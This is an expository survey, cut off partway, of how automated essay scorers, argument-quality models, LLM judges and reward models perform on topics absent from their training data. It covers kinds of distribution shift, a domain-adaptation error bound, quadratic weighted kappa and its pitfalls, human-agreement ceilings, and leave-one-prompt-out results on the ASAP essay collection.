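# How well automated judges of reasoning and argument work on topics they were not trained on

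## What these scorers do and what makes a topic unseen

An automated scorer is a program that rates the quality of a text or piece of reasoning. Schools and testing companies use scorers to grade essays, and AI developers use them to compare language models' answers and to train new models. Most scorers learn from examples that people have rated, and those examples leave out most subjects. Suppose a scorer has learned from a few thousand pupils' essays about school uniforms, each graded by a teacher, and a teacher then gives it an essay on nuclear power. It will return a grade, but whether that grade is close to a competent human's depends on what it learned from the uniform essays. Learning to recognise a reason that supports a claim may help it grade the new essay, but learning that good essays mention the price of blazers won't.

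### The kinds of scorer

Essay scorers are the oldest kind. They take a student's answer to a set task (the essay prompt) and score it on a marking guide's scale, sometimes with separate scores for traits such as organisation or word choice. Early systems used hand-picked features, while newer ones learn their own features with neural networks (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring*). Argument-quality models do a similar job on shorter passages, often a sentence or two for or against some proposition. They rate how convincing an argument is or pick the stronger of two, and are mainly used to rank arguments for search and debate tools.

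A judge is a language model that evaluates texts, either by following instructions alone or after further training for the task (fine-tuning). According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the judge most commonly receives a question and two candidate answers and decides which is better, with or without written reasons. Developers use these decisions to compare models, choose among several attempts at an answer, and provide feedback in training.

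A reward model takes a request and one response and returns only a numerical score. It is trained on pairs of responses to score the one someone preferred above the other. Developers then use the scores to select answers or to guide the training of another model. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so it can locate the step where a derivation goes wrong.

Monitors check another model for a stated property, such as an attempt to deceive the user, and return a score or an alarm that a human operator uses to decide what to inspect. Some use the model's written reasoning or outputs. Others, called probes, are small classifiers, often logistic regressions, that use the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text.

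### Why the new topic is the usual case

Scorers have to work on unseen topics because collecting new ratings for every topic is expensive. For essays, Zhang and colleagues observe that it is often impractical to get a large set of graded work on the topic of interest, while graded work on other topics may be abundant. *Topic Ontologies for Arguments* (2023) compared existing collections of arguments with broad catalogues of subjects and found that the collections concentrate on a subset of those subjects. *TACAM* (2019), a paper on finding arguments in text, trains a model on seven controversial topics and tests it on an eighth because no training set can be expected to contain every topic that users will ask about.

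Harder material also takes more work to rate. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains expert ratings of 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety, politics and other fields. Rating a short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes on average. At 5 minutes each, the dataset's 1,458 ratings would take about 120 hours. One person supplied 946 of the ratings.

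Cooper and colleagues picked questions that have no accessible true answer and no accepted method for settling them. A scorer would be most useful on such questions, but its mistakes there are also the hardest to catch. If it approves a bad argument about free will, there is no answer key to eventually expose the mistake, as there would be for an equation, so someone has to spend the 15 minutes needed to check the argument. As a result, research tends toward checkable subjects. Singh and colleagues, for example, test their judges on olympiad-style mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where an answer key determines the right verdict.

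### Three shifts that arrive together

A topic is unseen if none of the scorer's own training examples are about it. Studies that test on new topics usually change other things at the same time, which causes much of the confusion in this literature.

The uniforms scorer can face three kinds of shift. In topic shift, only the subject changes: the same pupils write about nuclear power, and the same teacher marks them by the same guide. In response shift, who or what wrote the text changes, as when the essays are still about uniforms but half the class hands in work from a language model. In standard shift, what counts as good changes, as when the pupils and subject stay the same but the school replaces a guide that rewards tidy organisation with one that rewards answers to the other side's objections. Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rubrics Change* that each rubric,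 or marking guide, defines its own function from essays to grades, so a new rubric is a new function to learn even if every essay stays the same. Their data contain 500 student essays, each graded under six rubrics, which lets them vary the standard using the same essays.

Some of these shifts can reduce accuracy much more than others. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a reward model picked the summary that people had preferred. The model did so 72.3% of the time when everything was in English, 70.3% when only the source texts were translated into French, Spanish or German, 65.7% when only the summaries were translated, and 64.4% when both were. Shifts need to be measured separately because the last figure alone would not have shown that most of the loss came from translating the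 summaries. However, the study changed the language rather than the subject, and it tested a model from 2023, so its results are little guide to how scorers handle new topics.

In natural data, it is hard to separate a change of topic from other changes. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) trains reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tests them on summaries of news articles, with the same human raters throughout, and counts this as a shift in the input alone. But news differs from Reddit in genre as well as subject, and arguably in what a good summary has to include. Artificial edits give more control but are less realistic. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of probes, builds some of its shifted tests by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

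### "Unseen" for a model that has already read the web

Older essay scorers were trained only on graded essays. A scorer built on a pretrained language model starts from a network already trained on a large part of the public web, including text about nuclear power. For such a scorer, an "unseen" topic is one missing from the scorer's own training examples, though the base model may have been trained on text about it.

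It is fine for a scorer to know about the subject already, just as a human marker of essays on nuclear power should know what a reactor does. But a good result on that topic may then come from pretraining rather than from anything the scorer learned from the topic of uniforms.

A separate issue is whether a scorer's base model has already seen the test essays, either alone or with their grades. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction between web pages that contain only a test question and pages that also contain its answer. Seeing the grades is worse, because the scorer could then reproduce them without judging the essays.

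*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that the web corpus C4, used to pretrain several language models, contained the test sets of several benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) masked parts of questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam over many subjects, had six models fill the gaps, and flagged 72.5% of the sampled questions as memorised. It is debatable how much of this is memory, because a model that knows the subject might also guess the masked text. DeepSeek-R1, one of the six, partially matched masked answer options at a rate of 76.6% but recalled no masked word exactly, which the paper classes as a distributed form of memorisation. The paper's rewording test is harder to explain by subject knowledge alone. When indirect references replaced the original wording, accuracy in law and in ethics fell by 0.20 on average, more than in any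 other subject.

Language-model judges may have seen the essays they score during training, because many essay-scoring studies use ASAP, a collection of graded student essays that has been public since 2012. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a single-author preprint, Sunkavalli (2026) gave judges the first 150 words of essays from ASAP and from a Brazilian collection and compared the judges' continuations with the real text, using synthetic essays as a control. None of the 22 combinations of judge and collection showed suspicious overlap. This is mildly reassuring but far from proof, because a model can learn from a text it cannot recite, and the test checked for the essays' wording, not their grades.

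### Cues that carry over and cues that do not

The scorer learned a set of cues from the uniform essays, which are features of a text that went with high grades. These cues fall into three kinds, and each kind fails in a different way.

Surface cues are length, grammar and fluency. A sentence without a verb is a fault whatever the essay's topic, and designers of scorers for new topics have made use of this. Zhang and colleagues list grammar errors and sentence structure among the features that topics share. *Towards Prompt Generalization* (2025) adds automatic grammar correction to an essay scorer and reports notable gains on unfamiliar essay prompts for the traits "conventions" and "sentence fluency". Where command of the language makes up much of the grade, a scorer may lose very little accuracy on a new topic. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026)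 tested a scorer on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, covering eight essay prompts that were absent from its training data. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, stayed between 0.677 and 0.730, and closeness in theme to the training essays made no measurable difference. But all eight essay prompts belong to one exam with one scoring scale, so little besides the topic changed, and the shift was probably an easy one.

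Surface cues such as length and style tend to stop predicting quality when the writer changes. In the data of Cooper and colleagues, the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, and the critiques from language models are disproportionately weak. The researchers suspect that a scorer could do well on their data just by picking up such differences. Cues like these are called shortcuts because they correlate with quality in the training data but are not what makes a critique good. A test that varied only the topic would not reveal this problem, since a scorer that had learned to reward length and style might stay accurate on a new philosophical topic with the same writers. It would lose that accuracy once a language model began to produce long, polished and empty critiques.

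Structural cues concern how the argument works, such as whether the reasons bear on the claim and whether the essay meets objections. Kumar and colleagues use six traits of this kind, including how clearly the essay links its evidence to its main point and how far it responds to other viewpoints. Adding these traits gave mixed results on essays and rubrics that were both new, although they seem the most likely cues to transfer because their descriptions don't mention a subject. The best of four ways of adding them raised macro F1 (a measure of correct classification that weights all grade levels equally) from 0.353 to 0.403, but two of the four did worse than using no traits. A language model produced the trait labels, and nobody checked them by hand.

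One obstacle is that detecting a structural cue can require knowledge of the subject, even when the cue means the same thing across subjects. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018) examined the errors of a model that looks for arguments on topics outside its training set. In the sample, 61 of the missed arguments referred to something related to the topic without naming it. The model missed, for example, the link between nuclear energy and working conditions in uranium mines, which is clear to anyone who knows where reactor fuel comes from. Relevance also depends on what the other side has already said. Cooper and colleagues give the example of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everybody. The objection that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of value is sensible against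 a bare statement of it, but nearly irrelevant against a version limited to finite cases.

Content cues are facts and stock arguments, and they transfer worst to new topics. *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020) includes both school uniforms and nuclear energy among its topics, and its sample sentences on nuclear energy concern the cost of power plants, clean generation and reactors as terrorist targets. Only cost has an obvious counterpart in a debate about uniforms. Neighbouring topics share more. *Topic Ontologies for Arguments* points out that an argument about black markets can be used against both a ban on drugs and a ban on guns. Zhang and colleagues object to removing content cues because a scorer without them cannot tell whether an essay keeps to its topic, which is part of what the marker has to grade. Scorers also seem to use content whenever it is available. In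 the argument-mining study of 2018, models that received some examples from the target topic emphasised topic-related information over topic-independent features. High accuracy on familiar topics may therefore depend in part on cues that will be missing from new ones.

### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one kind of data to another. Their setting is simpler than grading, with only two labels, say pass and fail. The source domain (uniforms) supplies labelled examples, and the target domain (nuclear power) is where the classifier has to work. Each domain consists of a distribution of texts, $D_S$ or $D_T$, and a rule that assigns the correct labels. Let $H$ be the set of all classifiers that the training method could produce. Then every classifier $h$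 in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')].$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of nuclear essays that $h$ labels wrongly, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the same share for uniforms.

The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how much the two sets of texts differ in ways that classifiers of this type can detect. Any two classifiers from $H$ disagree at some rate on uniform essays and at some rate on nuclear essays. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs in $H$. Estimating it requires texts on both topics but no grades, and using a finite sample adds an error term that shrinks as the sample grows. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell the two topics apart; the better it succeeds, the larger the divergence.

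The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of errors on the two topics that any single classifier in $H$ could reach. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that $\lambda$ is zero if both topics follow the same labelling rule and $H$ contains that rule.

The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that attains this minimum. On nuclear essays, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate on uniform essays plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on uniform essays is, in turn, at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

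Topic shift and response shift change the texts and so affect the divergence, while standard shift changes the labelling rule and affects $\lambda$. To see how large $\lambda$ can get, suppose the two sets of essays look statistically identical to the scorer, so the divergence is zero, and 30% of the essays on each topic argue mainly from personal experience. These essays pass under the guide for uniforms but fail under the guide for nuclear power, which requires published evidence. The guides agree on the other 70%. Any label a classifier gives an essay that argues mainly from personal experience is wrong under one of the guides, so the classifier's two error rates add up to at least 0.30. A classifier that makes no errors on uniforms mislabels 30% of the nuclear power essays, and training it on more essays about uniforms would not help. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes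 that reducing the divergence during training may not be enough when no classifier does well on both domains.

Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling rules to differ little between domains in practice. One of their examples was a spam filter applied to a new user's email, and users mostly agree on what spam is. The assumption is much less safe for arguments, because a good reason in ethics and a good reason in engineering may have little in common.

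The bound also only limits how large the error can be, so a scorer may still do well when the divergence is large. The TOEFL scorer, for example, did about equally well on near and far themes. For scorers built on language models, the bound is usually too high to be useful as a number. A flexible scorer can avoid a large $\lambda$ by detecting the topic and applying a different rule to each, but the same flexibility means that $H$ contains pairs of classifiers that agree on every essay about uniforms and disagree on every nuclear one. Half the divergence is then 1, and the formula allows any error rate. Training only on essays about uniforms gives no basis for choosing between the two classifiers in such a pair.

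## How accuracy on new topics is measured

To test a scorer on new topics, researchers group human-rated texts by topic. They set aside all the texts on one topic, train the scorer on the rest, and compare its scores for the texts they set aside with the human ratings. In a leave-one-topic-out test, they do this once for each topic and average the results.

Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, ran such a test on 304 posts from online debate portals, about 20 on each of 16 controversial topics. Three experts had rated every post from 1 to 3 on overall quality and on 14 narrower qualities such as clarity. To score the posts on each topic, Wachsmuth and Werner trained a support vector machine, an older learning method that works from hand-picked features, on the other 15 topics. They also tuned it only on those 15, to keep out information about the topic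 being tested. Its ratings of overall quality were off by 0.37 points on average, on a scale only two points wide. A baseline that gave every post the average rating from the training data was off by 0.45 points, so learning from the text removed less than a fifth of the error.

The last step is to compare the result with accuracy on seen topics. It is better to measure both on the same test essays, because some topics are harder to grade than others and comparing across topics would mix difficulty with unfamiliarity. Suppose a researcher has 100 test essays on nuclear power and grades them with two scorers. The first scorer's training data included other essays on nuclear power, while the second learned from the same number of essays, all on other topics. Any difference in accuracy between the two comes from not having seen the topic. Wachsmuth and Werner report no result for seen topics,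 so their test measures how accurate the scorer was on new topics but not how much accuracy it lost because the topics were new.

### Choosing what to hold out

A topic can be as narrow as one question or as wide as a school subject, and the measured accuracy depends on which the researcher holds out from training.

| Held out | What training may still include | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
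| One essay on nuclear power | Other essays on the same essay prompt | Grading more essays on a task the scorer has learned |
| One essay prompt on nuclear power | Essays on a different essay prompt about nuclear power | Grading a new task in a familiar subject |
| The whole subject of nuclear power | Essays on other subjects by the same pupils, with the same markers | Grading a new subject in the same school |
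| A whole dataset | Only essays from other collections | Grading elsewhere, with new writers and perhaps a new marking guide |

The same choice arises when testing judges and reward models. If a dataset has several answers to every question, a random split of the answers puts the same questions in both the training and test sets. Holding out a whole dataset is the most demanding test but the hardest to interpret, because it usually involves all three shifts at once.

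Splitting essays at random into training and test sets lets a scorer train on the same topics it is tested on. If 1,000 essays are spread evenly over eight essay prompts and a random fifth are used for testing, the test set has about 25 essays on each prompt and the training set has about 100. The scorer can learn each prompt's average grade and the stock arguments that earned high marks, which helps it score the test essays but would not help with a ninth prompt. Zhang, Su and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models*, divided a collection of essays about charts and diagrams so that no essay appeared in more than one part. This is a reasonable way to compare scoring methods, but essays on the same prompt can still appear in both the training and test sets.

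In the debate-portal test, predicting overall quality from a post's words and phrases gave an error of 0.39. Using pretrained word vectors gave an error of 0.45, no better than the baseline. Wachsmuth and Werner attribute these weak results to splitting the data by topic, but they didn't also test a random split, so it is unknown how much sharing topics between training and test posts would have lowered the error. Post length alone gave the lowest error of all, 0.36, so this shortcut still worked on new topics.

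### A scorer that knows only the topic

A leak can be badly misleading. Suppose four essays on topic A have human scores of 4, 5, 4 and 5, and four on topic B have scores of 1, 2, 1 and 2. A scorer recognises the topic and outputs that topic's average score, 4.5 or 1.5, regardless of what else the essay contains.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and is 1 when they follow it perfectly. It is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations. Both sets have a mean of 3. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 20 for the human scores and 18 for the scorer's, and the products of the paired deviations sum to 18. So the correlation is $18/\sqrt{20 \cdot 18} \approx 0.95$.

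But the scorer gives every essay on a topic the same score, so it cannot distinguish a 4 from a 5 within a topic. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the scorer ranks the better essay higher, also partly hides this failure. Of the 24 pairs with different human scores, 16 combine an essay on A with one on B, and the scorer ranks all of them correctly. The other eight combine essays on the same topic, and the scorer ties them. If a tie counts as half right, pairwise accuracy is 83% over all pairs but 50%, the same as guessing, within either topic.

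The scorer has no average to output for a third topic. Suppose it outputs the overall mean, 3, instead, and the new essays have human scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Its mean absolute error, the average size of its mistakes, is then 0.5 points, the same as on A and B. A researcher looking only at this number would conclude that the scorer transfers perfectly.

Computing each measure within a topic and then averaging across topics avoids the distortion that pooling causes. Pooling is especially misleading when essay prompts use different scales. Uto (2026) notes in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that the scales in ASAP have between 4 and 61 levels, so a scorer could get a high pooled correlation just by recognising the essay prompt.

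### Quadratic weighted kappa and the harsh scorer

Essay-scoring studies mostly report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the disagreement between scorer and human with the disagreement that would arise if the scorer handed out the same grades at random:

$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(L-1)^2}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays with human score $i$ and scorer's score $j$, and $L$ is the number of levels on the scale. The chance count $E_{ij}$ is the total for human score $i$ times the total for scorer's score $j$, divided by the number of essays. The weight $w_{ij}$ makes a two-point error count four times as much as a one-point error. Take ten essays on a scale from 1 to 3:

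| | Scorer: 1 | Scorer: 2 | Scorer: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Human: 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Human: 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The scorer makes three one-point errors, each weighted 0.25, so the top sum is 0.75. By chance, 5.0 essays would be one point off and 1.5 two points off, so the bottom sum is $5.0 \times 0.25 + 1.5 \times 1 = 2.75$. QWK is $1 - 0.75/2.75 \approx 0.73$.

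The main reason to prefer QWK to a plain count of matching grades is that it corrects for chance. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), an essay-scoring study, notes that giving every essay the most frequent score can match the human grade 60% of the time or more, while kappa is 0. Similarly, if the topic-average scorer rounds its outputs up to 5 and 2, its QWK is 0.90 over all eight essays but 0 within each topic.

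A scorer can rank essays perfectly and still be harsh, for example by giving 1, 2, 3 and 4 to essays that deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its correlation is 1 and its pairwise accuracy is 100%, so neither measure reflects the harshness. Mean absolute error, at 1 point, and QWK, at 0.71, both reflect the error, but a scorer that was one point too generous would get the same two values. To find the direction, a study also has to report signed bias, the average of the scorer's grade minus the human grade, which is −1 here. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports signed bias beside QWK.

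Uto uses an approximation that separates ranking from harshness. With $r$ for the correlation, $\mu$ for the means and $\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the scorer's ($s$) and human ($h$) grades,

$$\mathrm{QWK} \approx r \cdot \frac{2\sigma_s\sigma_h}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_h^2 + (\mu_s - \mu_h)^2}.$$

For the harsh scorer, $r$ is 1, both variances are 1.25 and the means differ by 1, so QWK is again $2.5/3.5 \approx 0.71$. Suppose the essays on another topic are more alike and deserve 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the scorer gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both variances fall to 0.25 and QWK falls to 0.33, although the scorer is just as harsh and still ranks the essays perfectly.

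A scorer that grades too harshly but ranks answers well can still help a developer pick the best of several answers to one question, but it gives pupils grades that are too low. Harshness is also easier to correct than poor ranking, which has no comparably quick fix. A teacher can grade a few dozen essays on the new topic, estimate the average gap between those grades and the scorer's, and add that gap to the scorer's grades.

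Studies that report different measures are hard to compare. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and could extract quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) from 38 and a correlation from 22. The QWK values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Some studies gave only their best result and others gave an average, and the reviewers chose not to calculate an overall mean.

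### Objections to QWK

Under a common guideline, an automated scorer should reach a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of at least 0.70 before it is used alongside human raters. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, show that a scorer can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its skill. They trained scorers on ASAP essays with two human scores each and combined the two scores in different ways. On the first essay prompt, a simple scorer (a ridge regression) got 0.662 when the target was the mean of the two scores and 0.740 when it was their sum. Doewes and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider scale. However, the sum is twice the mean, and doubling every score leaves QWK unchanged, so the cause is presumably that rounding removes half-points from the mean but doesn't affect the sum.

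QWK also depends heavily on how the grades are distributed. In an artificial case from the same paper, two raters agree on more than 99% of 1,000 essays, but their QWK is only 0.488. That low value seems defensible, because nearly all the essays have a score of 9 and matching on them is weak evidence that either rater can recognise a poor essay. The result of another manipulation in the paper is harder to defend. Swapping the number of agreements at two score levels raised QWK from 0.599 to 0.855, even though all the errors stayed in place.

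Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, object to this dependence in general. They compare two sets of 100 essays graded pass or fail. The scorer and the human agree on 80 essays in each set, but kappa is 0.60 when half the essays deserve a pass and 0.49 when 80 do. (With only two grades, QWK and ordinary kappa are the same.) They conclude that comparing systems across datasets is very difficult. This is the most serious objection for tests on new topics, because the distribution of grades can easily change with the topic.

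Critics have proposed several replacements. In experiments by Doewes and colleagues, linear weights, which make a two-point error count twice as much as a one-point error, reduced the effect of summing the scores. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, favour variants of Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) instead keeps QWK and adds two measures, one for the ranking and one for accuracy at each score level. For new topics, the most useful option seems to be to keep QWK and also report correlation and signed bias for each topic. This allows comparison with older work and shows whether a drop comes from the ranking or the scale.

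### Eight essay prompts make a sample of eight

ASAP has between 723 and 1,805 essays on each of its eight essay prompts. That is a large sample of essays, but for estimating how well a scorer will do on a new prompt, the sample size is eight. The study of TOEFL essays also covered only eight prompts.

Uto's results can show how much this matters. He trained and tested a scorer based on BERT, an early pretrained language model, separately on each of the eight ASAP essay prompts. Its QWK ranged from 0.647 to 0.824, with a mean of 0.752. If these eight values had come from a leave-one-topic-out test, and the only uncertainty were in which essays were sampled, the 95% interval around the mean would be roughly ±0.01.

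Resampling by topic gives a more realistic interval. The researcher draws eight essay prompts at random from the eight, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They average the QWK values of the drawn prompts, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages, which here is about 0.71 to 0.79. With so few topics, this range is still a little too narrow. A standard t-interval on the eight values runs from 0.70 to 0.80, about five times as wide as the interval based on essays.

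Comparisons between two scorers are limited in the same way. If two scorers were equally good, one or the other would still win on at least seven of eight essay prompts about 7% of the time, so winning seven of eight is not significant at the usual 5% level. Wachsmuth and Werner correctly base their significance test on the 16 per-topic errors rather than the 304 posts. But they treat the scorer's errors and the baseline's as independent samples, although both come from the same 16 topics, and a paired test would have been more sensitive.

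Ratings can also be nested more than once. An examiner may grade one answer on several criteria, and according to the handwritten-examinations study, resampling the criteria one by one ignores the dependence among criteria from the same answer. Adding more studies does not help either if they all reuse the same tasks. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results on short answers by schoolchildren, all from the same ten questions. His statistical model rightly includes an effect for each question, but this does not add evidence about other questions.

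### The human ceiling

Human raters disagree with one another, and no scorer can match their ratings more closely than the noise in those ratings allows. Uto calculates this limit by treating each rating as a true score plus a random error. If true scores have variance $\sigma_T^2$ and errors have variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the reliability of one rating and of the mean of two ratings is

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \rho_2 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

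A scorer that always found the true score would have a QWK of about $\sqrt{\rho_2}$ with the mean of the two ratings. One that made errors as large as a single rater's would reach about $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$. Both are higher than the QWK between the two raters, which many studies treat as the ceiling, because the mean of two ratings is less noisy than either one. The limits differ a lot between essay prompts in ASAP:

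| QWK | Essay prompt 4 | Essay prompt 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two human raters | 0.851 | 0.629 |
| Limit for a scorer as noisy as one rater | 0.885 | 0.697 |
| Limit for a perfect scorer | 0.959 | 0.879 |
| Uto's BERT scorer | 0.764 | 0.723 |

Judged by the last row alone, the scorer is slightly worse on essay prompt 8 than on essay prompt 4, but compared with a single human rater, it is slightly better on prompt 8 and well short on prompt 4. Whether a benchmark still has room for progress also depends on which limit is used. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) suggests that ASAP could be considered saturated. The strongest scorer in Uto's comparison averages 0.817, which is above the average limit for a scorer as noisy as one rater (0.805) but well below the limit for a perfect scorer (0.926).

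The ceiling can fall on a new topic even if the raters are equally careful on both. Suppose their errors have a variance of 0.5 on both topics, while true scores have a variance of 1.5 on the old topic and 0.5 on the new one, where the essays are more alike. The ceiling for a perfect scorer drops from 0.93 to 0.82. A researcher who saw a scorer's QWK drop by 0.11 might blame the scorer, even though a perfect scorer would have shown the same drop. Checking for this requires at least two independent ratings of each essay on both topics.

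Uto's calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If raters share a bias, averaging does not remove it, and the limit for a scorer that finds the true score may be lower than Uto calculated. A scorer that learns the bias can also appear more accurate than it is. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) predicted human scores from students' demographics alone. On one essay prompt, about seeking multiple opinions, the predictions reached a QWK of 0.81, above the 0.70 guideline. The paper treats this as a sign of bias in the human scores, though differences in schooling could also contribute.

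In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) test whether a language model can take one human rater's place. Their data contain 631 German answers to eight tasks in economics and medicine, rated on 103 criteria. Each criterion has its own human benchmark instead of a single ceiling for all of them. Replacing a human rater with the best combination of model and instructions kept or improved agreement on 91 of the criteria. However, the benchmark is easy to meet on criteria where the human raters barely agree.

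Hardy's analysis is a reason to check whether low human agreement explains a scorer's poor result on a new topic, rather than assume that it does. He included the agreement between human raters on each question in his statistical model and found no observable effect on how well language models scored the answers. Some of the questions that people found easiest to score were the hardest for the language models. However, with only ten questions, he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

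## Essay scoring on essay prompts the scorer has not seen

Most research on this problem uses ASAP, the Automated Student Assessment Prize data. It contains 12,978 essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10, on eight essay prompts. The usual test is leave-one-topic-out, with each essay prompt as a topic. Ridley, He and colleagues (2020), in *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer*, give these figures for the collection:

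| Essay prompt | Genre | Essays | Mean length in words | Scale | Essays with lowest score | Essays with highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument | 1,783 | 350 | 2–12 | 10 | 47 |
| 2 | Argument | 1,800 | 350 | 1–6 | 24 | 7 |
| 3 | Response to a text | 1,726 | 150 | 0–3 | 39 | 423 |
| 4 | Response to a text | 1,772 | 150 | 0–3 | 312 | 253 |
| 5 | Response to a text | 1,805 | 150 | 0–4 | 24 | 258 |
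| 6 | Response to a text | 1,800 | 150 | 0–4 | 44 | 367 |
| 7 | Narrative | 1,569 | 250 | 0–30 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Narrative | 723 | 650 | 0–60 | 0 | 1 |

When an essay prompt is held out for testing, the scorer may have little training data from the same genre and may face a different scoring standard, as well as a new topic. Holding out essay prompt 4 leaves three others of the same genre in the training data, but holding out essay prompt 7 leaves only one, essay prompt 8, with 723 narratives. Raters also used the scales differently. More than one in six essays on essay prompt 4 got the lowest score, while none on essay prompt 8 did, and only two of those got 15 or less out of 60. A scorer that has learned to give weak essays the lowest score will be much too harsh on essay prompt 8 because the raters' standard differs, rather than because the topic is new.

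### Reading parts of speech instead of words

Neural essay scorers usually turn each word into a vector that reflects its meaning. This works well on familiar essay prompts but badly on new ones. Ridley and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sentences, "I think computers are necessary" and "I believe censorship is useful". The first responds to essay prompt 1, on the effects of computers, and the second to essay prompt 2, on censorship in libraries. The sentences may be equally good, but their vectors are far apart, so what a network learns about one helps little with the other. Two word-based networks designed for familiar essay prompts averaged QWKs of 0.286 and 0.435 on unseen ones. Uto's BERT scorer averaged 0.752 when he trained and tested it on the same essay prompts.

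The Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer replaces each word with a tag for its part of speech. Both example sentences then become pronoun, verb, noun, verb, adjective. The network turns each tag into a vector, detects patterns in short runs of tags, and combines these patterns into a vector for each sentence and then one for the essay.

The scorer adds 86 features to this vector, all computed by fixed rules. They cover length, readability, sentence complexity (such as clauses per sentence), variety (such as the number of different words) and sentiment, measured as the proportions of positive, negative and neutral sentences. None of them depends on the essay prompt. A final layer turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

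The scorer rescales each feature separately within each essay prompt, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose essays on prompt 3 have between 50 and 350 words, and those on prompt 8 have between 100 and 900. A 300-word essay gets a length value of $(300-50)/300 \approx 0.83$ on prompt 3 and $(300-100)/800 = 0.25$ on prompt 8. The network therefore learns from an essay's length relative to others on the same prompt, which is more likely to carry over to new prompts than a raw word count.

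However, this means the scorer needs a batch of essays on the new essay prompt before it can score any of them, although the essays can be ungraded. When Ridley and colleagues calculated the ranges from only 10% of the new essays, accuracy fell slightly. But 10% is still about 70 to 180 essays, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a teacher with a class of 30.

Rescaling the output is simpler. If the network outputs $\hat{y}$ and the new scale runs from $a$ to $b$, the score is $a + \hat{y}(b-a)$. An output of 0.5 becomes 7 on essay prompt 1 and 30 on essay prompt 8. This method assumes that the middle of one scale means the same as the middle of another. The table gives reason to doubt that assumption.

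The scorer averaged a QWK of 0.686 over the eight unseen essay prompts, matching the published average of TDNN, a two-stage method from 2018. TDNN first picks out the ungraded essays on the new essay prompt that seem best and worst, then trains a network on them as if their grades were known. This requires plenty of new essays, including some very good and very bad ones. Ridley and colleagues could not reproduce the published results, so they built a modified version, whose QWK fell to 0.556 when it had only 10% of the new essays.

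### How far hand-made features go

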